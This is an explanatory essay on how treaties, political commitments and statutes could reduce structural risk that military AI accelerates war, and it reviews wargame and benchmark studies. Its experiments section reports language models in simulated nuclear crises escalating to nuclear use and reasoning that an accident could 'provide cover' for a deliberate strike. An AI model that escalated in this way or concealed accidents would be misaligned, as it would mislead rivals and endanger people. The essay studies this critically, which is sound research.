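# How law could reduce the risk that AI accelerates war

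## How AI could make war more likely, and where law can act

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, steer drones, sort intelligence and advise commanders. A new military technology can make war more likely even when every machine works as designed and nobody intends harm, because it can change what governments fear and how fast they must decide. Researchers call this structural risk, meaning risk that arises from changes in decision-makers' incentives and environment rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. Public worry about military AI mostly concerns misuse and malfunction. Structural risk does not depend on future superintelligence. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes a scenario in which existing AI systems influence whether and when a state goes to war.

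### Misuse, accident and structure

The idea comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses the technology to do harm (a forged video, a drone turned into a bomb), and accident, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend (a self-driving car that misreads the road). Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain and away from whatever made that step likely.

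Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an illustration. European armies mobilised by rail, on interlocking timetables that forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive and uncertain states into a general war, even though the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians and political scientists still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. The case therefore shows clearly how a technology could contribute to war in this way, but it is only weak evidence that the railways did.

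In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a harm structural if no change to one person's conduct, one system's alignment (its fit with its developers' intentions) or one system's safeguards would have prevented it. Structural risks have been compared to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off. The paper sets these risks aside because they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. Ordinary legal liability has trouble with them too, because it depends on finding someone who intended, risked or neglected something, and a war that grew out of mutual fear may involve no such person. Rules that rivals accept together have a better chance, because they can change the conditions that make war more likely.

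Critics reasonably find the category vague. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car detected her in time, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jumpy vehicle would look bad beside competitors' cars. The crash could be classed as an accident, negligence or a structural problem. Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. If so, the label does little to distinguish one such risk from another. In a comment on Krueger's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah added that "structural" suggests nobody in particular was in the wrong, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that its three categories (misuse, malfunctions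 and systemic risks) are not mutually exclusive.

The best reply is in the essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, not as a fixed list of risks. On that reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger and how much changing them would help. In a later comment, the essay's author went further and called the abstraction mostly confusing, saying it is enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all at once. The objection defeats any attempt to count structural risks. It is much weaker against the claim that where incentives are the main cause of a danger, punishing a culprit or repairing a machine will leave most of that danger in place.

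Specialists have taken war seriously as a way AI could lead to disaster. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports responses from 75 of the 135 researchers in AI safety and governance contacted in August 2020. One scenario was an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) caused by "some kind of war between humans, exacerbated by developments in AI". The catastrophe would not have happened without those developments, but its immediate cause is "the deliberate actions of humans", such as the use of AI-enabled or nuclear weapons. Respondents were asked to assume that an AI catastrophe had occurred and estimate the probability of each scenario. The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios, including war, was between 10% and 12.5%.

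That figure is conditional on a catastrophe, so it is not the probability of war, and it excludes wars that would not be existential catastrophes. Respondents rated their confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and for each scenario at least one of them answered 70% or more. The scenarios also overlapped, and the researchers advised treating the results with caution. Respondents answered in 2020, before the current generation of AI systems. They thought war was about as likely a path to catastrophe as a hostile superintelligence, which had been studied far more.

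### Five routes from AI to war

Speed is the most familiar concern. When sensors, targeting software and missiles all work faster, a government has less time to find out what is happening before it must respond. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes an example from the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition, and one strike targeted the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

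A fast missile and a short distance probably account for most of that, so the episode is better evidence of how little time some states already have than of what AI adds. Su and colleagues see a significant incentive for Pakistan to respond by using more AI to speed up its nuclear-related reactions. The loss of time matters because time used to be a safeguard. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) credits the absence of direct great-power war during the Cold War partly to decision times of hours and to direct communication between the superpowers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that even a hotline is less useful when military decisions happen faster than the call. AI might also give leaders more time by detecting an attack sooner, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a non-profit organisation, lists improved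 confidence in warnings among the technology's opportunities. Much depends on whether armed forces use the extra time to check the warning or simply act earlier.

AI may also make weapons easier to find and destroy. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after surviving an attack. So long as both sides have it, a first strike "would be suicidal", as Nikita Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview. Software that searches sensor data for submarines and mobile missile launchers could undermine confidence that these forces would survive. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, which argues for road-mobile missiles because American submarines may become vulnerable. They also cite researchers at Tsinghua University who describe Chinese and Russian fears for mobile launchers.

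Disarming a large nuclear power would be extraordinarily hard. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would have to prevent launch on warning (retaliation based on sensor data, before any warhead lands), destroy the submarines within minutes and catch the mobile launchers, all at once. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could overcome the available countermeasures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report his view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but answer that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to launch. They seem right, because a government in a crisis acts on what it believes about its submarines and cannot test whether that belief is correct.

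AI also makes it harder for states to judge a rival's strength and intentions. Satellites can count bombers and silos, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may each expect to win the same war. If a drone crosses a border, the other side may not know whether a leader ordered it or software chose the course. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, a work on AI models in simulated nuclear crises, cites James Johnson's argument that opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling on which stability depends. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, add that nobody knows where states' red lines lie. It is unclear, for example, how a nuclear power would react to a strike on its data centres. Such uncertainty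 leads to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows in intensity or scope because one side crosses a line it did not mean to cross or did not know was there.

Rivalry can also push armed forces to field systems they would rather test for longer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". US officials have since sounded much less reluctant. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War, as the current administration calls the Department of Defense, issued three memoranda setting out what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a "wartime-speed" agenda. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction to commanders that "the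 risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth counted barriers in test and evaluation among the "operational risks" to be removed. These statements don't establish what the forces actually deploy, but they show rivals that the US government is openly accepting more risk in exchange for speed.

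Finally, machines that fight in place of soldiers may make it politically easier for governments to use force. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a RAND dissertation, uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It suggests that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, reducing the economic cost and raising the political benefits of fighting. The evidence on public opinion is mixed. Earlier research found that people support force more readily when weapons such as drones spare their own troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) argues that this effect may be overstated because governments choose weapons to suit the conflict, so people who hear about drones may imagine a different kind of war. The RAND dissertation found no significant effect of robotic weapons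 on Russian support for an intervention.

### When striking first looks better than waiting

A small calculation shows how these pressures combine. Suppose that a government in a crisis believes, with probability p, that its rival is about to attack. If it strikes first, it pays a cost c, which covers retaliation, its other losses and the political price. If it waits and the attack comes, it loses L. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. Waiting therefore carries an expected loss of p × L, and striking first looks better when c is smaller than that, or

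p > c/L

Suppose c is 60 and L is 100, in any unit of harm. The threshold is then 0.6, so the government strikes only if it thinks the probability of an attack is above 60%. If AI helps the rival find and destroy more of the government's missiles in a surprise attack, L might rise to 200 and the threshold would fall to 0.3. The government would then have a reason to strike even if it thought the probability of an attack was only 40%, although neither side had become more aggressive and no machine had failed.

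The cost of striking can move too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike with three quantities: the probability π that it disarms the rival, the damage D from retaliation if it does not, and a fixed cost I of attacking. In those terms

c = I + (1 − π)D

With I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.5, c is 60, as in the example. If better tracking raises π to 0.8 and L stays at 100, c falls to 30 and the threshold to 0.3. If L also doubles to 200, the threshold falls to 30/200, or 0.15. Using force with fewer political consequences also lowers c, while the law on self-defence may raise it by adding to the consequences of an unlawful first strike. The effect reinforces itself, because a rival that knows the threshold has fallen has more reason to expect an attack, which raises its own p.

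More time gives a government a chance to revise p, the probability it assigns to an attack. Suppose p is 0.1 at the start of a crisis, and the government's warning system sounds an alarm that is nine times as likely during a real attack as otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an attack by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, so p rises to 0.5. The government strikes if its threshold is 0.3 and waits if it is 0.6. Now suppose it has ten more minutes to decide, and in that time a second, independent sensor detects nothing, which is five times as likely if there is no attack. The odds fall to 1:5 and p to about 0.17, below both thresholds. These figures are invented, but a similar situation arose in 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

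Different legal tools affect different parts of this calculation. Transparency between states can lower p. If a government explains what its systems do and which decisions it reserves for people, its rival can more easily find an innocent explanation for what it sees. A notification rule, a duty or undertaking to tell another state about a specified activity or incident, can do the same for a single event. Once a state has announced a drone exercise, drones on the rival's radar are much weaker evidence of an attack. Neither tool works if the rival disbelieves the message, which is why there is interest in verification. Transparency can also raise p if the facts it reveals are alarming.

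Limits on deployment can lower L. If rivals keep certain systems away from each other's nuclear forces, more of those forces would survive a surprise attack, and L would fall from 200 back towards 100. Limits can also protect the time available to revise p, for instance by requiring a human decision before a weapon fires, so that the second sensor's report arrives before the order to fire. Domestic statutes and rules for suppliers can impose similar limits on one country's forces, and can directly address the temptation to skip testing.

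The model is simplified. Leaders do not work with an exact value of p, and they have more than two options. Su and colleagues describe how a frightened state can disperse its missiles, build more silos or adopt launch on warning. Launch on warning makes a false alarm far more dangerous. The model also leaves out wars that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues fear that states could face this kind of pressure in a race towards AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

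### Treaties, political commitments and statutes

States can write the same limit into several kinds of instrument, which differ mainly in what happens when someone breaks it. A treaty or protocol legally binds only the states that join it. A breach gives the other parties a legal claim and, if it is serious enough, grounds to suspend the treaty. But no higher authority can force a state to comply, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe see as the main reason structural problems are harder to solve between countries than within one. Parties can also leave. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a case where rivals held off the destabilising effects of a technology, "at least for a while". The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002.

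A political commitment is a public undertaking between states that creates no legal obligation. It needs no ratification, so leaders can make one quickly, and their successors can drop it without breaking any law. A state that breaks one risks damage to its reputation and a response from the other side. Much of what states have agreed so far about military AI takes this form. Su and colleagues recount that in 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden both stressed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the states that endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that made a similar point.

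A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that reduces secrecy or improves communication between rivals without limiting their forces, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test. It may or may not be legally binding, since states can put it in a treaty or in a declaration. Either way, it acts on p but not L, which makes it easier to agree on but limits what it can achieve. Generous and colleagues recommend confidence-building measures on the deployment and capabilities of AI systems. They also want states to explore treaties, but concede that all of these options are imperfect.

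A domestic statute binds the ministries, officers and companies of one country. Courts can enforce it, auditors can check compliance and the legislature can withhold funding, so in daily practice it may constrain an armed force more tightly than a treaty does. However, it does not bind a rival, and legislators can repeal it if they fear it handicaps their own side. It will reassure a rival only if the rival can see the rule and has some reason to believe that the forces obey it.

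## What experiments show about AI and escalation

Researchers can't stage a real crisis to test how AI affects it, so the evidence comes from games and surveys. In some, language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) play or advise the leaders of rival states. In others, officers and officials respond to an invented crisis in which the rival uses AI or has just shot down a drone. The results support some of the ways people fear AI could lead to war better than others, and the drone studies partly contradict one of them.

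### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender (scored −95) through a return to the starting positions (0) and all-out conventional war (100) to a tactical nuclear strike (450) and strategic nuclear war (1000). Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but not their scores.

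At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Nine games had no time limit except a maximum of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were given a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. In one deadline game, it launched a limited nuclear strike on the last turn after writing that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover".

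| Model | Average action score, open-ended | Average action score, deadline | Games won, open-ended | Games won, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 25% | 38% |

(Win rates leave out games between copies of the same model.)

The deadline hardly changed the averages for Claude and Gemini, but it raised GPT-5.2's to the level the other two were already at. The study shows that a model can look restrained under one set of conditions and behave very differently under another, but it does not show that deadlines make language models in general more aggressive.

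GPT-5.2 also reached strategic nuclear war (1000) twice, both times because the simulation's accident rule escalated its action. It had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes (725) in the other. Under the rule, any nuclear-level action, including nuclear signalling, had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming an action one to three steps higher. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game.

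Accidents occurred in 86% of games, roughly as expected. With a 10% chance per turn, a side that makes ten nuclear-level moves has a 65% chance of at least one accident. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. It could have told its rival, but the models sometimes reasoned that leaving the matter unclear could help them. Claude, for instance, reasoned that an accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. Rules for reporting accidents face the same difficulty, because a state that escalated on purpose has a strong incentive to call it an accident.

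Several features of the design pushed the models towards escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. The deadline games also used more frightening scenarios. In one, the models read that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate". In another, they read that, faced with national annihilation, "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. The deadline was a final turn, and a model had as long to reason on turn 15 as on turn 1. The games therefore tested how a model behaves when it has one last chance to act, rather than when it has little time to think.

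### The same question, asked five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for recommendations, because a model that advises a government does not normally win or lose territory. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, used 151 scenarios written by two international relations scholars. Half concerned escalation, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers placed different states in the scenarios and added sentences that increased the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Each model answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

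In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended using nuclear force in fewer than 2% of its answers.

GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games but almost never recommended them in the benchmark, which has no score, no opponent that strikes back and no final turn. How often a model uses or recommends nuclear weapons in one set-up therefore gives a government little evidence of how the same model would behave in another.

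The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this probably comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The researchers set it at 1, a fairly high value. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

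Models' answers depended more on which state they were advising than on added pressure. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues caution that a difference between states is not necessarily a bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. But the benchmark did not test whether models also predict that North Korea will do what they would recommend to it. If they do, an analyst who relies on them may overestimate the chance of an attack.

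The answer options also affected the results. When the researchers reran a small sample with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of the answers on escalation and in 14 of the 24 on arms control. In all 14, the models proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list had not included.

These results matter for any law that requires armed forces to test a model before using it. Asking a model each question only once proves very little. Good behaviour in one area also does not guarantee it in another. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

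### How far the set-up can be changed

Concern about escalating models goes back to a 2024 experiment by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. They had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. According to the policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, all five escalated, some as far as nuclear use. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only one not trained on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. A position paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent and nuclear choices were rare.

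*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and human national security experts responded to the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The comparison is valuable because most of the other studies have no human baseline. Without one, a result such as nuclear threats in 20% of answers is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often experts would recommend a threat in the same scenarios.

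In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter tested how much of the escalation an ordinary user could remove. They rebuilt Rivera's game around Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model, at the original temperature, to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Telling it to balance objectives against risks cut the score by 28%, and giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

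Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. It used only one model, the games still escalated somewhat under every treatment, and the researchers did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. Telling the model to think about de-escalation made it de-escalate more, which is useful, but a commander who wants bolder options could also change the instructions to get them. If a fifty-word instruction can halve the escalation score, a rule that covers only the choice of model misses much of what determines its advice. The rule would also have to cover the model's instructions and settings, and who may change them.

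Even the direction of some effects is unsettled. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark, also led by Jensen, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations of any state. Both results may be correct, since the two benchmarks used different models and questions, but neither supports a general claim about which countries AI will push towards war.

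### Human players facing machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes an exploratory game that is the best known of those with human players. In it, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. A rule that fixes how much human control a weapon must have would remove this way to signal resolve. That would probably be a small loss, because a rival can read the signal only if it can see how autonomous the systems are, and even then may mistake the change for preparation to attack.

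RAND's study was a single wargame with no comparison group, so it shows that speed can cause escalation but not how often it does. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* makes the same criticism of the whole field, which it says had relied on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames. In early 2023, CSIS researchers ran a randomised wargame with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a nuclear-armed state whose rival was attacking an ally. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that the rival had some. Everything else was identical, including the rival's moves, which the researchers had scripted to become steadily more violent.

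In the first round, before any shooting, the two groups responded with about the same force and gave similar estimates of the risk of later nuclear escalation. Their responses differed in the third round, after the rival had launched large conventional strikes. Players who knew about the rival's AI answered with limited strikes, while those who did not know about it chose a more aggressive conventional response. The latter group described this as escalating to de-escalate, and as a way to make up for what they did not know.

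This is the most direct experimental support for transparency between states about military AI, but it could be due to chance. CSIS reports six statistical comparisons between the groups, and only this one was significant. If knowledge of the rival's AI made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. Researchers should repeat the experiment with more players before states base a treaty on it. The result also suggests a limit to what transparency can do, because knowing about the rival's AI made no clear difference until the fighting was under way.

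### Drones and the missing pilot

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has run the most serious test of the fear that uncrewed weapons make force too easy to use. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to a scenario in which a hostile state had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was a similar plane with a crew of four, all of whom were killed.

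None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. Seven teams is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. In the discussions, players joked about sending the enemy a bill for the drone, whereas an officer whose team had lost a crew announced that "the gloves are off". In a separate survey of 158 US military officers, respondents also preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued.

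States have also shown restraint after losing drones in real incidents. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an expensive US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

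But Lin-Greenberg points out that if shooting down a drone is unlikely to bring retaliation, states will do it more often, as another of his wargames found. Governments are also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) therefore argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each incident less likely to escalate. Whether the total number of escalations rises or falls depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a border has ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 2% chance of escalating. If drones halve that chance but triple the number of incidents, the expected number of escalations rises from 0.2 to 0.3 a year.

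So a limit on drones near a disputed border could backfire if states replaced them with crewed patrols. They would fly less often, but the loss of an aircraft would be far more dangerous. Limiting how often either side flies there would avoid this problem. The implications for autonomous weapons are less clear. The Predator is remotely piloted, so a person is responsible for where it goes. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) quotes Lin-Greenberg listing what will happen as more drones become more autonomous among the unanswered questions. A state might forgive the loss of a machine but still react strongly to an attack a machine carried out on its own.

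### What carries over to real armed forces

No government has put a language model in charge of a nuclear arsenal. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between language models show how models behave but provide little evidence of how people would behave in a crisis. It also suggests that the models escalate because they are trained on published writing, which includes threats but leaves out most doubts about using nuclear weapons. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons but mostly express doubts in private.

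It is plausible that models have absorbed an exaggerated picture of resolve, although nobody outside the developers can check. The results would still be relevant, because such a model may pass that picture on to a staff officer who asks it for options. The effect depends on how much the model influences the officer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this kind of influence with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The study compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task.

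The cadets were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit and took a survey of about 12 minutes, in conditions very different from those in a command post under attack. Other research that Kahn and colleagues cite shows that people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A law that requires a human decision may therefore protect less as the software improves, unless it also requires training that keeps people alert to rare mistakes. People can also die when operators wrongly reject a machine's advice. In 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected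 its output and shot the plane down.

### Too little time, or a last chance

The findings on time pressure have the clearest consequences for law, but the experiments mix up two kinds. One is a shortage of time to think, which is the usual worry about machine speed. The experiments offer little evidence for it. RAND's game gives it some support, but CSIS and Lin-Greenberg did not give some players less time than others, and Payne's deadlines did not shorten the time for reasoning. There is more evidence from actual war. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to help identify targets, in the war against Iran. The system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Kahn and colleagues call such systems a key part of how the United States struck thousands of targets in a short period.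 At least some of the time saved was used to attack faster rather than to check more carefully.

Experienced players want more time in a crisis. In the CSIS games, those who knew about the rival's AI discussed attacking the part of the rival's network that supports decisions, partly to slow the crisis and give people a chance to respond. Between nuclear powers, such an attack is dangerous because the side under attack may think it is about to lose control of its forces. An agreed pause or a required human decision could slow events without an attack.

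The other kind of pressure comes from believing that this is the last chance to act, which is what changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. A longer decision period does little to reduce this pressure. Limits on systems that threaten the other side's nuclear forces reduce it more directly, because they make waiting less dangerous. Tests of military decision-support systems should also measure its effect by giving a model the same crisis with and without a final deadline. Payne's games did not include this comparison.

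## What existing international law says about the use of force

Members of the United Nations have accepted rules on when they may use force. These rules, known as the law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*), are separate from international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight once an armed conflict exists. A government that strikes first in a crisis has to justify itself under these rules, which adds to what it loses by striking, the c in the earlier calculation. How much they add depends on how strictly states read them, and AI makes several of the terms that states already disagree about harder to apply.

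### The ban on force and the exception for self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The only other exception in the Charter is force that the Security Council authorises. Neither article mentions any type of weapon. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in 1996 that the Charter's rules cover any use of force, whatever weapons a state uses (Roscini, 2026, *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*). In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that the Charter also applies to military AI.

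A state that responds to an armed attack with force must still meet two conditions from customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding. The force must be necessary, meaning that no peaceful alternative is reasonably available, although the state need not try negotiation first if it can reasonably expect negotiation to fail. The force must also be proportionate. Some lawyers judge this by comparing the size of the response with that of the attack. Most, including Roscini, compare the response with the force needed to end the attack, because stopping an attacker may take more force than the attacker used.

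The ICJ has applied the conditions of necessity and proportionality strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found US operations against Nicaragua unnecessary because they began months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the rebel offensive that supposedly justified them. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), it found that the United States had responded disproportionately by destroying two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft after a mine badly damaged one American warship but killed no one.

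### How close an attack must be

Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs", and states have long argued over whether they may use force before it does. The usual test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, calls force that meets this test anticipatory. Pre-emptive force is directed at a specific plan that will soon become an attack, and preventive force at a serious threat with no known time or place.

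Leys treats anticipatory self-defence as lawful and notes that few experts still think a state must wait to be hit. Roscini considers even that debatable and finds no legal basis for preventive force. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) reports that others would let a state act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", particularly against cyber operations or weapons of mass destruction. States have sometimes firmly resisted the broader claims. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* recounts that the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel had called anticipatory self-defence.

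AI would give governments a new kind of evidence for such claims. Deeks and colleagues describe software that estimates how likely a rival's preparations are to turn into an attack. According to *Computer says, “war”?*, contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested such tools. Roscini discusses an argument by the lawyers Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard that if AI predicts the future better than people do, the law should allow states to act earlier. Under such a rule, a state could claim a right to remove an erratic neighbouring leader because its software predicted that the leader would eventually attack.

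One problem with this argument is that attacks by one particular state on another are so rare that even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose that a rival attacks once in 20 years on average, and that a system checks for signs of attack every week. It detects 90% of coming attacks and raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet weeks. Over 20 years it will produce an average of about 21 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so about 4% of its alarms will be correct. These figures are invented, and a real system could do worse because its developers would have so little data to train it on. Deeks and colleagues point out that states have recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945, that the circumstances vary enormously, and that governments sometimes move troops only to bluff.

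Roscini argues that even if the forecast of an attack is right, the state would still have to show that force was necessary. If it learns of the attack six months ahead, it has six months to negotiate, impose sanctions or go to the Security Council. On Roscini's reading of the law, better prediction therefore makes an early strike harder to justify.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, states introduced terms such as "expanded imminence" to reshape the law on the use of force, and they remain deeply divided over those terms, according to *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* (Kgomosotho, 2025). Governments could use a secret AI system's estimate of the likelihood of an attack for the same purpose, and it would be harder to challenge. Deeks and colleagues want such systems to reveal the evidence behind an estimate, such as satellite images of troop movements, because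 a bare figure of 90% encourages leaders to act on it without knowing where it came from. They also warn that when one algorithm feeds another, a small bias in the first can distort everything that reaches the decision-maker.

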